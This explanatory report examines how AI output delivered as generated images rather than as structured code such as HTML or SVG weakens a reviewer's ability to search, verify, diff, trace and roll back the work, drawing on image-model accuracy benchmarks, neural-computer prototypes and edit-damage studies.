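# How AI output delivered as images instead of structured code affects oversight

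## What does an overseer lose when an AI delivers an image instead of code?

Generative AI systems produce slides, charts, diagrams and interfaces in two ways. A language model can write code that a separate program draws on the screen, or an image model can generate the finished picture directly. The results may look the same, but the difference matters to an overseer, meaning any person or program that has to check an AI's work before others rely on it. When the AI delivers an image, the overseer gets only pixels instead of a file whose contents software can read.

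Structured output consists of named, addressable parts, which means that a program can go straight to one part, such as the third cell of a table's second row, and read or change it. A web page in HTML has headings, table cells and links. A drawing in SVG, a text format for graphics, has circles, lines and pieces of text. Spreadsheets and slide files with real text boxes are also structured. A raster image is a grid of coloured pixels, with no record of which pixels form a word, a number or a shape. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue.

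A renderer turns a description into pixels. A web browser is a fixed renderer, which draws the same picture every time if the file, fonts and window size are the same. *Drawing to the Screen*, a chapter of the textbook browser.engineering, explains that downloading a page and showing it to the user are separate jobs. The description therefore still exists after the browser has drawn the page, and anyone can go back to it. An image model is a learned renderer. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, and the same prompt may give a different picture on the next run. Developers can often reproduce a picture by fixing the random numbers the model starts from, but this doesn't give them a list of the picture's parts.

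The choice between structured output and bare pixels predates AI. The course notes in MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* describe several ways for a program to draw the same graph of nodes and edges. It can create an object for every node, issue strokes that draw each circle and label, set the pixels directly, or combine these methods. Programmers now rarely set pixels directly because it takes the most work. Image models have removed that work, so presenting information as bare pixels has become practical again.

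### One results slide, made twice

Take a one-page slide of quarterly results. It shows revenue, costs and profit for four sales regions, twelve figures in all, and every figure comes from a spreadsheet. An AI system makes the slide once as HTML and once as a generated image, and the two look alike. In the HTML version, the East region's revenue of 4.3 million might sit in the file like this:

```
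<td id="east-revenue" data-source="q3.xlsx!B4">4.3</td>
```

The tag marks a table cell and the id names it. The data-source attribute, which the browser does not display, holds the address of the spreadsheet cell that supplied the number. In the image version, the same 4.3 is a small patch of dark pixels on a light background.

An overseer loses the ability to search the output directly. In the HTML slide, a reader can press Ctrl+F, type 4.3 and land on the cell. A script can search five thousand such slides and list every one that mentions the East region. The image has no text to match against, so somebody must first run OCR (optical character recognition), software that reads text out of pixels. OCR works well on large, clean type, but its output is still a guess, and it can read a slightly smudged 3 as an 8. It also produces loose strings with positions on the page, so the software must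 then use the string's position under the headings to work out that this 4.3 is a revenue figure and belongs to East.

That matters more once the overseer wants to test the slide against its data. For the HTML version, a short script can compare the twelve cells with the twelve spreadsheet entries and check that revenue minus costs equals profit in each row. The script gives the same answer on every run and reports which cell failed. For the image, the overseer can run OCR before the same script or use an image judge. An image judge is a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) used to decide whether a picture meets stated requirements. Either way, the test now has its own error rate. If the OCR or the judge reads each figure correctly 99% of the time, independently, it reads all twelve correctly about 89% of the time (0.99¹²), and about eleven in every hundred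 correct slides raise a false alarm. A more worrying mistake is for a judge to pass a slide with a wrong figure, because nobody looks again at a slide that passed.

Next month East's revenue turns out to be 4.5, and the AI produces a new version. Software can compare the two HTML files and print a structural diff, a list of the named parts that differ. If only one part changed, the reviewer has one entry to read. The nearest equivalent for two images is to subtract one grid of pixels from the other. This works when the image tool leaves every untouched pixel exactly as it was. But when a learned renderer repaints the whole slide, the edges of letters and the shading shift a little everywhere, so the subtraction shows differences across the whole slide. Raising the threshold to hide small differences doesn't help, because a changed digit is also a small difference, so the reviewer ends up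 comparing the two images side by side.

Structured code does not guarantee a clean comparison either. If a model rewrites the whole HTML file and renames everything, a one-digit change will produce a long diff. Readers raised a milder form of this complaint when HTML became fashionable as an AI output format. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of HTML*, a set of notes on that debate, lists among their objections that HTML produces noisy diffs, unlike plain Markdown, and that an interactive page can hide things a plain text file would show at a glance.

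Tracing a number to its source depends even more on how the file was built. The attribute in the example is claim-level provenance, a record of which source supports a particular statement or number, and a reviewer who doubts the 4.3 can follow it to cell B4. HTML doesn't require the AI to write that attribute, and many web pages lack it. But HTML does provide a place to attach the record to the number so that the two can move together, which a raster image lacks. The image's maker can put a source line at the bottom of the slide, or keep a separate file that maps regions of the image to spreadsheet cells, but that map becomes outdated as soon as redrawing the image moves a column. A prompt that listed the twelve figures is a useful record of what someone asked for, but it doesn't show whether the image matches the request.

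The two versions differ most when the overseer needs to undo one change. Suppose the AI corrects East's revenue, then rewords the title, then changes the background from white to grey, and the correction turns out to be a mistake. In the HTML file, the overseer can put the old value back in one cell without affecting the title or background. With the image, the overseer has only poor options. Going back to the file from before the correction also discards the new title and background. Cutting the old number out of the earlier picture and pasting it in leaves a white rectangle on a grey slide. Asking the model to change the figure back is a fourth edit, and someone then has to check all twelve figures again because the model may also change the other eleven.

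All five operations are still possible on the image in some form, but each exact, easy step becomes an estimate, and the estimates depend on one another. Checking an undo, for example, relies on reading the image, which relies on OCR or a judge. The loss is slight for a single slide that a person will read carefully anyway. It grows with the number of slides and revisions, which is also where AI systems save people the most time.

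### From text to HTML to pixels

In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, outlined where he thought AI output formats were heading. *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output* (Karpathy, 2026) starts from his view that people prefer to speak to AI systems and get pictures back, since around a third of the brain handles vision. His progression begins with raw text, which takes effort to read. The second stage is Markdown, a light notation for headings, bold type and tables, which was the default at the time. The third is HTML, which was still becoming the new default. After some unnamed steps, the progression ends with interactive video that a neural network generates directly. Karpathy said the technology for this last step did not exist yet, and he left open how exact, procedural software would combine with generated pixels.

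*HTML as the New AI Output Format* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post, presents the list of formats as a spectrum, with each format suited to some situations. Karpathy himself makes the stronger claim that the formats are a progression with an end point. The steps in that progression affect an overseer very differently. Moving between raw text, Markdown and HTML changes how convenient the output is to check, but each leaves a file that a person or a script can open, while moving to neural video removes that file.

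The move to HTML was well under way that spring. In *Using Claude Code*, posted on 8 May, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an argument for requesting HTML instead of Markdown by Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Willison had preferred Markdown since the days when GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and HTML used too many of them. With that limit gone, a model can include diagrams, widgets and navigation in an explanation. *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* (Allen Pike, 2026), from the end of May, was more cautious. Pike expected that general-purpose agents would need a while before they returned compelling HTML for arbitrary requests, and noted that HTML's bulk still slows down real-time use.

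By October, Karpathy was recommending diagrams, interactive pages and made-to-order explainer videos, according to *AI大神Karpathy最新洞察* in the Chinese newsletter 恶人笔记. Karpathy's reason was that people will spend more and more of their time understanding what models produce, and that human work will shift towards supervision as models take over the lower-level work. The newsletter adds that models can already write such videos as code for Manim, an open-source library for mathematical animation. These videos have a structured source, the Manim script, which names each object and the order in which things move. A reviewer can read the script without watching the video.

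Flipbook, an experimental browser from the spring of 2026, displays every page as an image. It was online by late April; the software index ecosyste.ms lists an open-source imitation that a programmer started on 23 April. According to the makers' description, which beSpacific's *Flipbook* reproduces, the page contains no HTML, no code and no specific links or fields, and the image model paints all of the text, sometimes imperfectly or in the wrong place. Fast Company Middle East's *Apple's HyperCard comes back to life* explains that when a user clicks, the system analyses the region under the click, infers what the user is curious about and generates a new picture on that subject. An optional mode animates the pages as video.

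The makers, Zain Shah, Eddie Jiao and Drew Carr, expect the text to get better as image models improve. That is reasonable to expect for spelling, but correct spelling would not restore the features that daniliants-com.pages.dev's *Flipbook* lists as lost, which are copy and paste, accessibility, search indexing and the find command. An image of text lacks all of them until another program extracts the text, as the OCR on many phones now does.

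An overseer loses even more of the ability to trace a claim to its source. Flipbook's facts come from both automated web search and what the image model learned in training, according to beSpacific's copy of the description, and a sentence in the image looks the same whichever source it came from. The reporter for Fast Company Middle East clicked through to the Fallen Angel statue in Madrid's Retiro park and got a picture that looked nothing like it. Clicking on the statue in that picture brought up a page with pretty drawings of the real one. Each page was a newly generated image, whereas on an ordinary website both pages could have pointed to one photograph, and correcting that photograph would have fixed them both.

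Flipbook is a prototype, and Shah called it a "house of cards", loosely assembled from open models and other companies' services. But its makers want it to eventually take actions, such as researching and booking a trip inside the generated canvas. An overseer would then want to know what the user agreed to pay, and a picture of a button and a price is weak evidence of that.

### Screens with no program behind them

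Flipbook paints pages. Two research projects have tried to paint an entire running computer. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, a paper from Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST, built video models that take in a user's actions and generate the next screens of a terminal or a desktop. They describe the system as a loop of two steps, update and render:

$$\text{state}_t = F(\text{state}_{t-1}, \text{screen}_t, \text{action}_t)$$

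$$\text{screen}_{t+1} \sim G(\text{state}_t)$$

The subscript t numbers the moments. An action is whatever the user does, such as a key press or a mouse movement, and the hidden state is everything the system carries forward. The function F combines the previous state, the current screen and the action into a new state. G uses that state to assign a probability to each possible next screen, and the sign ∼ means that the system draws one of them. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how both functions behave. In the prototypes, the hidden state consists of video latents, the compressed arrays of numbers that a video model works on before decoding them into pixels.

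An ordinary computer also has a state that it updates and a screen that it redraws, but programmers named the parts of its state and defined what they mean. They decided that a folder would be an entry in a directory table with a name and a creation time, so other programmers could write tools that list folders, log their creation and restore them. In a neural computer, training produced the state and nobody assigned meanings to its parts. An engineer can save the hidden state at every step, but the log would be a long series of numbers with no key to which of them, in what combination, indicate that a folder exists. Zhuge and colleagues draw the same contrast when they locate a conventional computer's source of truth in explicit programs and explicit machine state, and a neural computer's inside the learned system.

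The researchers ran into this problem in their own evaluation. The real terminals in the training data had text buffers that recorded the correct characters, but the generated terminals had only frames. To score them, the researchers ran the OCR program Tesseract on five pairs of real and generated frames from each video and compared the resulting strings. After 60,000 training steps, 54% of characters matched, and 31% of lines matched exactly. Tesseract may have caused some of the mismatches, since the score alone can't show whether the model drew a letter badly or Tesseract misread it.

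When a real terminal prints a sum, a program has computed it, and the overseer can read that program and run it again. The generated terminal showed only a picture of a result, and no Python ran. Zhuge and colleagues gave the terminal model 100 simple arithmetic problems, and it displayed the right answer to 4% of them, compared with 2% for Google's Veo 3.1 and 71% for OpenAI's Sora 2. More detailed prompts raised the terminal model's score to 83%, but the researchers credit this mainly to steering, since a fuller prompt can contain strong hints or even the answer itself. The image looks the same whether the number came from the model's internal processing or from the prompt.

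Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralOS*, had earlier built a similar imitation of an Ubuntu Linux desktop. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one moment to the next, holds the state, and a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, generates each frame. To test whether the system kept track of earlier actions, the researchers created a folder, closed the file manager, waited and opened it again. On real Ubuntu, one command would show whether the folder exists. On NeuralOS, they had to measure how far the pixels where the icon should appear differed from a reference picture, then apply a cut-off. By that measure, the folder appeared in 52% to 62% of the trials in which they had created it, depending on the delay, and in at most 3% of the trials in which they had not. To find the mouse pointer, they trained another model to estimate its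 coordinates from the image.

NeuralOS also shows that a convincing picture can reveal little about the state behind it. On clips of up to 20 seconds, human raters did only slightly better than chance at telling it from the real desktop. Yet on a set of difficult moments, such as the opening or closing of an application, its next screen showed the correct type of change 37.7% of the time, though some of the mismatches may be harmless differences in timing. The team knew that a fluctuating disk-space counter could give the system away, and in one version of the rating test they cropped the bottom of the screen to hide such artefacts. The model generated a plausible number for the counter in each frame, with no disk to measure. A figure on a generated results slide could likewise look plausible without coming from any data.

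These are early prototypes built on older video models, and their accuracy figures will soon be out of date. More accurate image generation will not supply the missing state, because the overseer will still have nothing to list or query. Zhuge and colleagues recognise this, and their requirements for a mature neural computer include reproducible behaviour within a version, changes that happen only through explicit updates, and traces that people can inspect, replay and roll back. An overseer already has something close to this with the HTML slide, but the prototypes do not yet provide it.

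### Pictures that models draw through code

Karpathy's end point was based on the assumption that richer visuals would eventually need a network that generates the image directly. By late 2026, there was good evidence of a move towards code instead. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, a post of 28 November, Willison (2026) observed that the language models of the previous six months had become much better at visual design, which they do by writing code. Willison asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style poster about the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot. Gemini produced an SVG file with an illustrated bird, curved lettering and a row of statistics. Willison's main point was that "everything is editable", either in the text of the file or by hand in a drawing program.

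Willison grants that image models have improved too. They now edit existing pictures competently, keep details intact over several rounds, and remain the better choice for photorealistic images. But zooming in can still reveal odd glitches, and the models draw letters as shapes, without the consistency of a real font. The pictures are also "inherently flat", so a user can describe a change or scribble on the image but cannot select one element and move it. Designers therefore face the same undo problem as in the results slide example.

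The poster also shows that an overseer cannot rely on code alone. Some of its text overflowed the coloured shapes meant to hold it, and Willison had to send back screenshots to get that fixed, because Google's AI Studio does not render SVG and the model could not see its own mistakes. A script that compares twelve cells with a spreadsheet would have missed the problem, because it checks the text and not how the text is laid out. A person or a model still has to look at the rendered page. The statistics needed checking too. The model had found them by web search, including a record 325 living birds, up from 51, and Willison himself confirmed that they were right.

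Willison's comparison is one practitioner's judgement, and it concerns usefulness to designers more than safety. It does weaken the assumption that good-looking output must be delivered as an image. By November, Anthropic's Claude models were producing attractive presentations and website designs entirely through code, although Willison had thought the company's lack of an image model to rival those of OpenAI and Google was a serious gap in its products.

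Even code-drawn pictures vary in how much they leave for an overseer to read. Willison's list includes the HTML canvas, an area of a web page where a script paints directly. If the AI had drawn the results slide there, the browser's find command wouldn't find the 4.3, just as it doesn't in the generated image, but the reviewer could still search the script for the number.

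## How often do generated images get text and data wrong, and do readers notice?

An image model that receives all twelve figures for the quarterly results slide can still leave out a region, misprint a digit or draw a bar at the wrong height. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) gives a detailed count of such errors. Its benchmark is a fixed set of 600 tasks with a scoring method. Each task is to generate an infographic, which combines charts with text, icons and illustrations.

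The team gathered 42,315 real infographics from Statista, Visual Capitalist and an existing research collection, and chose 600 covering 30 chart types. For each one, a vision-language model drafted a description of the design and a table of the underlying data, and people corrected both. The description and table together became the prompt, so the image models received every number and did not have to look anything up.

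To score the results, Tang and colleagues wrote 5,259 yes/no questions, most often between 7 and 11 per image. Some came from the prompt, such as whether the title matches the one requested. Others came from three requirements that visualization experts added. Completeness means every data item appears and nothing extra does. Order means the items follow the intended ranking. Encoding means sizes and positions match the numbers, so a bar for 80 is twice as long as a bar for 40. Anything ambiguous or half right counted as wrong. An image judge answered the questions, so the scores include its mistakes as well as the image models'.

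Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked first of the ten models. It got 90% of questions right overall, but it got every question right on only 49% of its images.

| Model | Questions right | Images wholly right | Completeness | Encoding | Order | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 49% | 84% | 86% | 90% | 98% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61% | 6% | 34% | 37% | 47% | 95% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 55% | 12% | 38% | 48% | 44% | 60% |
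| Nano Banana | 48% | 2% | 18% | 31% | 27% | 65% |
| Qwen-Image | 36% | 1% | 10% | 13% | 19% | 56% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 35% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 16% | 61% |
| P-Image | 34% | 0% | 8% | 15% | 19% | 58% |
| Image-01 | 13% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| HiDream-I1 | 11% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 19% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 9% |
| Average | 39% | 7% | 21% | 26% | 27% | 54% |

The models failed most on the data. On average, they passed 21% of the completeness questions, compared with 54% for titles and 66% for decoration. The gap was especially wide for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which got 95% of titles right but only 34% of data sets complete. Nano Banana Pro had the same weakness, though less severely. When asked for a chart of the 15 most visited websites, with a circle for each, it drew 16 circles and gave some the wrong colour.

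Some of these tasks may have been easier than they look, because the original infographics were online and could have been in the models' training data. Tang and colleagues tested for this with 100 infographics published after December 2025. Most models scored about the same, but OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 52% to 29%, so its score in the table may be too high.

### From 90% of questions to 49% of images

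The gap between the two headline figures is mostly arithmetic. An image counts as wholly right only if it passes every question, and there are about 8.8 questions per image. If each answer is right with probability p, and one error makes another no more or less likely, then for n questions

$$P(\text{wholly right}) = p^{\,n}, \qquad 0.90^{8.8} \approx 0.40$$

With 10% of answers wrong, the average image has about 0.9 errors. If errors were independent, about 40% of images would have none. The actual figure is 49%, so the errors must be concentrated in fewer images. The images with errors, 51% of the total, average about 1.7 errors each, compared with about 1.5 if errors were independent.

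The bunching has at least two likely causes. Some charts are harder than others. The ten models together averaged 53% on pie charts but 25% on bump charts, where crossing lines show how a ranking changes over time. A single mistake can also make a chart fail several questions. For example, a missing bar makes the data incomplete and may also spoil the order.

Errors bunch together in the same images much more with GPT-Image-1.5. It got 55% of questions right, so if errors were independent, about one image in 200 would be entirely correct, but 12% were. That is twice the share for Seedream 4.5, which got more questions right. Someone choosing between the two for finished slides by question score would therefore pick the model that produces fewer fully correct images.

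The same formula gives the accuracy a model would need. For 95% of images to be wholly right,

$$p = 0.95^{1/n}$$

For 95% of images to be free of errors, a model must get 99.4% of items right if each image has 9 items, and 99.9% if each has 40, which is not many for a dense infographic or a page of a financial report. At 99% per item, about a third of 40-item images would contain an error. These figures assume that errors occur independently. If errors cluster in the same images, the required accuracy is lower, and in the extreme case where every item in a faulty image is wrong, 95% per item would be enough. Nano Banana Pro's errors are only slightly clustered, so the stricter figures are the better guide for a model like it.

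A single completeness question in this benchmark can cover nine car brands. If a model passes such questions 84% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets about 98% of the individual brands right. A reader who checked three brands on one of its charts would find no errors about 94% of the time, even though about one chart in six contained an error. Checking a few items in an image is therefore weak evidence that the rest of it is correct.

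### What newer models do better

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-Image-1.5 with GPT-Image-2 and then, in September, with ChatGPT Images 2.5 (called GPT-Image-2.5 for developers). In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promises "more accurate content" in images that include real-world information, but gives no error rates for text or data. It also reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Most of those are presumably not charts, but if even a small share are, there are far too many to check by hand.

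Image models have become better at copying short pieces of text, but long text spread over several parts of an image is harder. *UltraText Bench* (October 2026) has 432 prompts in English and Chinese for scenes such as shop fronts, receipts and menus. Each prompt supplies the exact wording for four to twelve areas of text. On the English prompts, Qwen-Image-2512's combined score fell from 86.5 at the easiest level to 42.9 at the hardest. Clear lettering can also be wrong. Z-Image-Turbo scored 3.81 points higher than Z-Image-Base for clarity but 14.76 points lower for fidelity, which covers whether the text is accurate and complete. An image judge gave the scores, and such judges can read a misspelt word as the correct one.

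A label in a scientific figure has to be correct and attached to the right part of the drawing. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (June 2026) tested nine models on 1,300 illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals. It divided each illustration into pieces of text, objects, relations (such as an arrow from one object to another) and layout features. A piece of text scored nothing unless its wording was exactly right. Correctly worded text earned half its marks for being readable and half for being in the right place.

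GPT-Image-2 ranked first for following instructions, with an average of 0.664 out of 1. It scored 0.886 on layout, 0.809 on objects, 0.573 on relations and only 0.389 on text. GPT-Image-1.5 had scored 0.710 on layout and 0.361 on text, so layout improved much more than text did. Roughly half of the text in GPT-Image-2's figures matched nothing in the prompt or the original illustration, though some of it may have been garbled versions of labels that belonged there.

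A smaller test from the same month also found text to be the weakest point. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) compared a commercial science-illustration platform with two general image models on eight tasks. The platform scored 0.98 on content, structure and drawing conventions but 0.74 on text, and the general models scored about 0.6 on text. When asked to draw the PI3K/AKT/mTOR cell-signalling pathway, Qwen-Image labelled it "PI3P/AKT/MOTOR". Eight tasks are too few to rank the systems, and the test did not include GPT-Image-2.

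GPT-Image-2.5 has so far done little to improve the accuracy of text in infographics. In November, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChartGalaxy++*, gave image models a machine-readable list of everything an infographic should contain, then compared the list with what software could extract from the finished image. GPT-Image-2 and the more precise version of GPT-Image-2.5 both scored 86.2 out of 100 for matching the listed text, while Nano Banana Pro, the oldest of the three, scored 89.4. A score of 86.2 doesn't mean that 14% of the letters were wrong, because the software can also misread text or pair it with the wrong entry. But all three models were scored the same way, so their results can still be compared.

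### Working out the content and painting it

The newer OpenAI model did improve on harder prompts. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 prompts that are deliberately difficult but have answers a viewer can check. One asks for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and another for a printed page with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". Under strict scoring, an image passes only if it meets every hard requirement. The researchers also tested language models that wrote a web page instead of generating an image, and had GPT-4.1 rate how good some of the systems' pictures looked.

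| System | All prompts | Text | Quantities | Looks (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 20.8% | 5.2% | not reported |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 30.4% | 13.2% | 5.51 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 62.2% | 24.3% | not reported |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 5.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5% | 65.4% | 40.8% | 4.61 |

The researchers chose prompts that would expose failures, so the low scores are more useful for comparing rows than for estimating how often these models fail at ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra passed the most prompts by writing code, but its pictures looked worse than those of GPT-Image-2.5, which passed far fewer.

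Code explains only part of that lead. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 generated the images, the image model's pass rate more than doubled. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Many failures therefore came from working out what the picture should contain, which a language model can do in advance. Rewriting brought the image model almost level with GPT-6 Astra on text but left it well behind on quantities, which suggests that drawing an exact number of objects is a separate difficulty. A rewriting tool built for image prompts made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the language model's reasoning.

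Results on IGenBench suggest that infographics written as code are not necessarily more accurate. In September, *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on all 600 tasks. A language model that wrote the whole infographic as SVG or HTML got 82% of questions right and 32% of images wholly right, compared with 90% and 49% for Nano Banana Pro, which generated the images directly. The language model was probably Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team used for its main system, and newer models write better visual code. Code can still contain a wrong number or leave out a data series, just as an image can, but a script can find the error in code.

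InfoAgent uses an image model to paint the illustrations and code to draw the exact text, numbers and charts. It reached 93% and 59% with a stage that checked and repaired its output, and 88% and 45% without that stage. In a test on a separate set of 200 requests, the score for required text fell from 96.5 to 85.2 when the image model had to paint the exact text as well. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that painting text introduces errors. However, the image model was Qwen-Image, and a stronger one would probably have lost less. The InfoAgent comparison did not include GPT-Image-2 or GPT-Image-2.5, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's newer models have passed Nano Banana Pro's 49%.

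### Good looks and accuracy

Two earlier benchmarks compared generated diagrams with the figures that researchers had made for their own papers. *PaperBanana* (January 2026) used the human figures as the reference, with a score of 50. Nano Banana Pro scored 65.5 for looks and 43 for faithfulness to the paper, so its diagrams were more attractive than the originals but less accurate. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 37 for looks and 4.5 for faithfulness.

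*AIBench* (March 2026) suggests the opposite. Nano Banana Pro scored 77.8 overall, compared with 70.1 for the original figures and 61.6 for GPT-Image-1.5. Nano Banana Pro's largest lead over the originals was in topology, or how the parts of a diagram connect, where the originals scored only 58. Researchers often simplify a figure and leave the details to the text, so a good original may score poorly on a test of whether the diagram shows every connection. If so, the result shows that the model can follow a description closely, but is weaker evidence that its diagrams are better.

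These results and the ratings in *GenOlympiad* give no reason to assume that an attractive picture is accurate. There is much less evidence on whether readers assume so anyway.

### What readers notice

Readers can spot some errors from the image alone, such as a misspelt title, a bar that is too short for its label or percentages that add up to 130. But if the results slide shows East's revenue as 4.8 million instead of 4.3 million, and the bar and the total match the wrong figure, a reader can catch the error only by checking the spreadsheet. Tang and colleagues describe the faults in generated infographics as easy to overlook, which is plausible, but they measured the models' accuracy and did not test whether readers missed them.

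The closest thing to a measurement of human checking is the user study in *VizLinter* (2021), which presents a tool for finding design mistakes in charts. Participants were asked to find and fix the mistakes themselves. They took 97.7 seconds per chart on average, or about 27 hours per thousand charts, and still left some mistakes uncorrected. For instance, only some participants realized that the size of a mark cannot represent a negative number. The study concerned poor design choices, not wrong values, and the time includes making the repairs. Participants could also edit the code behind each chart, which a reader of a generated image cannot do. Some mistakes were visible only in the code, and participants sometimes missed those too.

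Readers catch many bad charts. *I Came Across a Junk* (2024) sorted 2,227 flawed visualizations from an online gallery into 76 kinds of flaw, some misleading and others merely uninformative or off-putting. But a chart enters such a gallery only after somebody notices a problem, so the collection cannot show how many flaws people miss.

Some evidence suggests that a chart's appearance affects how much people trust it. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025) modeled people's trust in a chart using how beautiful they found it and what they inferred about its maker. People rated charts as more trustworthy when the maker seemed more professional at data analysis, and their sense of the maker's values and intentions also mattered. These are associations between ratings, so they do not prove that making a chart look better increases trust. They do suggest a risk with generated images, because an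 image model can produce a professional-looking chart with a missing row. That look used to be some evidence that a skilled person had spent time on the chart.

Existing methods could test this more directly. *Vistrust* (2023) separates trust in a visualization from trust in the data behind it, and reasoned trust from emotional trust. It applies these distinctions in a large online study of how visual complexity affects trust in science charts. *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (2022) makes scatterplots harder to read, for example by blurring the points or adding gridlines. It proposes measuring trust through games from behavioural economics and by asking people how clear a plot seems.

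None of these five studies was designed to test AI-generated images, and none planted wrong values in finished charts and counted how many readers caught them. They therefore don't show how often readers would notice the faults in Nano Banana Pro's infographics, 51% of which had at least one. An organization that relies on people to catch such faults by eye can't tell from these studies how often that check succeeds. Readers who judge an infographic by its headline are also looking at the part the model gets right most often, since Nano Banana Pro passed 98% of the questions about titles and 84% of those about whether the data were complete.

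## Can a reviewer see what an edit changed?

After someone first checks a results slide, people usually ask for changes such as a longer label, another row or a different page shape. After each edit, a reviewer has to check whether the AI made the requested change and whether it altered anything else. Unrequested changes to other parts of the deliverable, called silent damage, are easy to miss because the reviewer is looking at the part they asked to change.

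### Comparing named parts

A structural diff has to match parts of the old file to parts of the new one. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACE* how their AI slide editor does this. Each part keeps its id through edits, so an id in both versions identifies the same part, an id only in the new version marks an addition, and an id only in the old version marks a removal. If the ids don't settle the match, the software tries a unique name, then identical text, then the type and order of the parts. It then compares the text, font, colour, position and size of each matched pair, ignoring differences in position or size of less than 1%.

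Suppose East is the top row of the results slide, and a user asks for its label to become "East (including the Boston and Albany stores)". The longer label wraps onto three lines, so the row grows and the three rows below move down. The HTML source contains no coordinates for the rows, because the browser works them out, so the structural diff has one entry:

```
modified: east-label
  old text: East
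  new text: East (including the Boston and Albany stores)
```

If the software also compares positions on the rendered page, it adds three entries showing that the other rows moved down by, say, 48 pixels. If the AI had also changed South's profit from 0.7 to 0.9, that change would appear as a separate entry.

The reviewer still has to decide which entries in a diff are acceptable. A diff also doesn't show work the AI failed to do. Jang and colleagues point out that a slide the AI skipped and a slide that already met the request both produce no entries, so their software supplies a summary of the original slides alongside the diff.

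### Subtracting pixels

Pixel subtraction, the nearest equivalent for images, isolates an edit only if everything the edit left alone stays in the same place. Even if the image model copies every letter perfectly, the longer label pushes nine of the twelve figures down 48 pixels, so the subtraction marks both their old and new positions. South's profit shows up as a difference whether or not its value changed.

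Software could shift the three rows back up before subtracting. That works if the rows only moved, but an image model may also redraw the letters slightly differently. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of Google's Nano Banana on a four-panel drawing. An edit aimed only at the bottom-left panel also changed a girl's expression in the top-left one, because every edit passes the whole image through the model. Models differ in how much they repaint. In the satellite-image tests of *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's model was among the better ones at leaving the surroundings unchanged, while Grok often reconstructed the entire picture.

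One remedy, which *Visual Generation in the New Era* recommends, is to mark the area to edit and copy all other pixels back from the old image. This would work for a one-digit correction, and subtracting the old image from the new one would then show no change outside the marked area. It wouldn't work for the longer label, because the rows outside that area need to move.

### Reviewing the whole page again

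Without a reliable list of changes, the reviewer can't safely limit the check to the edited part. If a page has n items and the AI makes k edits, with edit i changing cᵢ items, the reading required is roughly

$$\text{structured output: } \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \qquad\qquad \text{image: } n \times k$$

The results slide has 20 items: a title, three column headings, four row labels and twelve figures. If ten edits each change one item, a reviewer can read ten diff entries instead of checking all 20 items on the image after each edit, which is 200 checks in total. On a page with 40 items, it would be 400 checks. Some structural diffs will be longer because an edit can move many parts, but a reviewer can filter out the entries that record only a change of position.

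The reviewer could also wait until the tenth edit and check the finished image once, which takes only 20 readings. That is reasonable if nobody uses the earlier versions. But if the reviewer finds a wrong figure, they won't know which edit introduced it and will have to search the earlier images for a version to go back to.

### How often edits cause damage

*INFOEDIT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured damage from both kinds of editing. The researchers built 1,000 infographics with editable sources, 800 in HTML and 200 in PowerPoint, and wrote four instructions for each, choosing edits that would force neighbouring parts to adjust. The first instruction lengthens a piece of text by 5 to 30 words. The second inserts up to five new elements, such as steps in a process. The third swaps the positions of one to three pairs of blocks, and the fourth changes the shape of the canvas, for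 example from portrait to landscape.

Eight image models received the rendered picture and the instruction. Three language models received the source code, and in one version of the test they also received the picture. Their edited code was then rendered. An image judge checked whether each edit carried out the request and whether all the other content survived, though parts could move or change size to make room. An edit succeeded only if it passed both checks.

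GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 62.0% of edits, and the best code editor, Gemini 3.1 Pro given both the code and the picture, succeeded on 61.6%. The next-best image model, Nano Banana Pro, succeeded on 41.6%, and five of the eight image models succeeded on 5% or less. The two leaders were good at different tasks.

| Task | GPT-Image-2: request done | GPT-Image-2: rest preserved | GPT-Image-2: both | Code: request done | Code: rest preserved | Code: both |
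|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen text | 99.0% | 86.7% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Insert elements | 85.4% | 80.7% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| Swap blocks | 29.0% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 69.0% | 78.4% | 60.2% |
| Reshape canvas | 96.3% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 71.8% | 47.2% | 46.8% |

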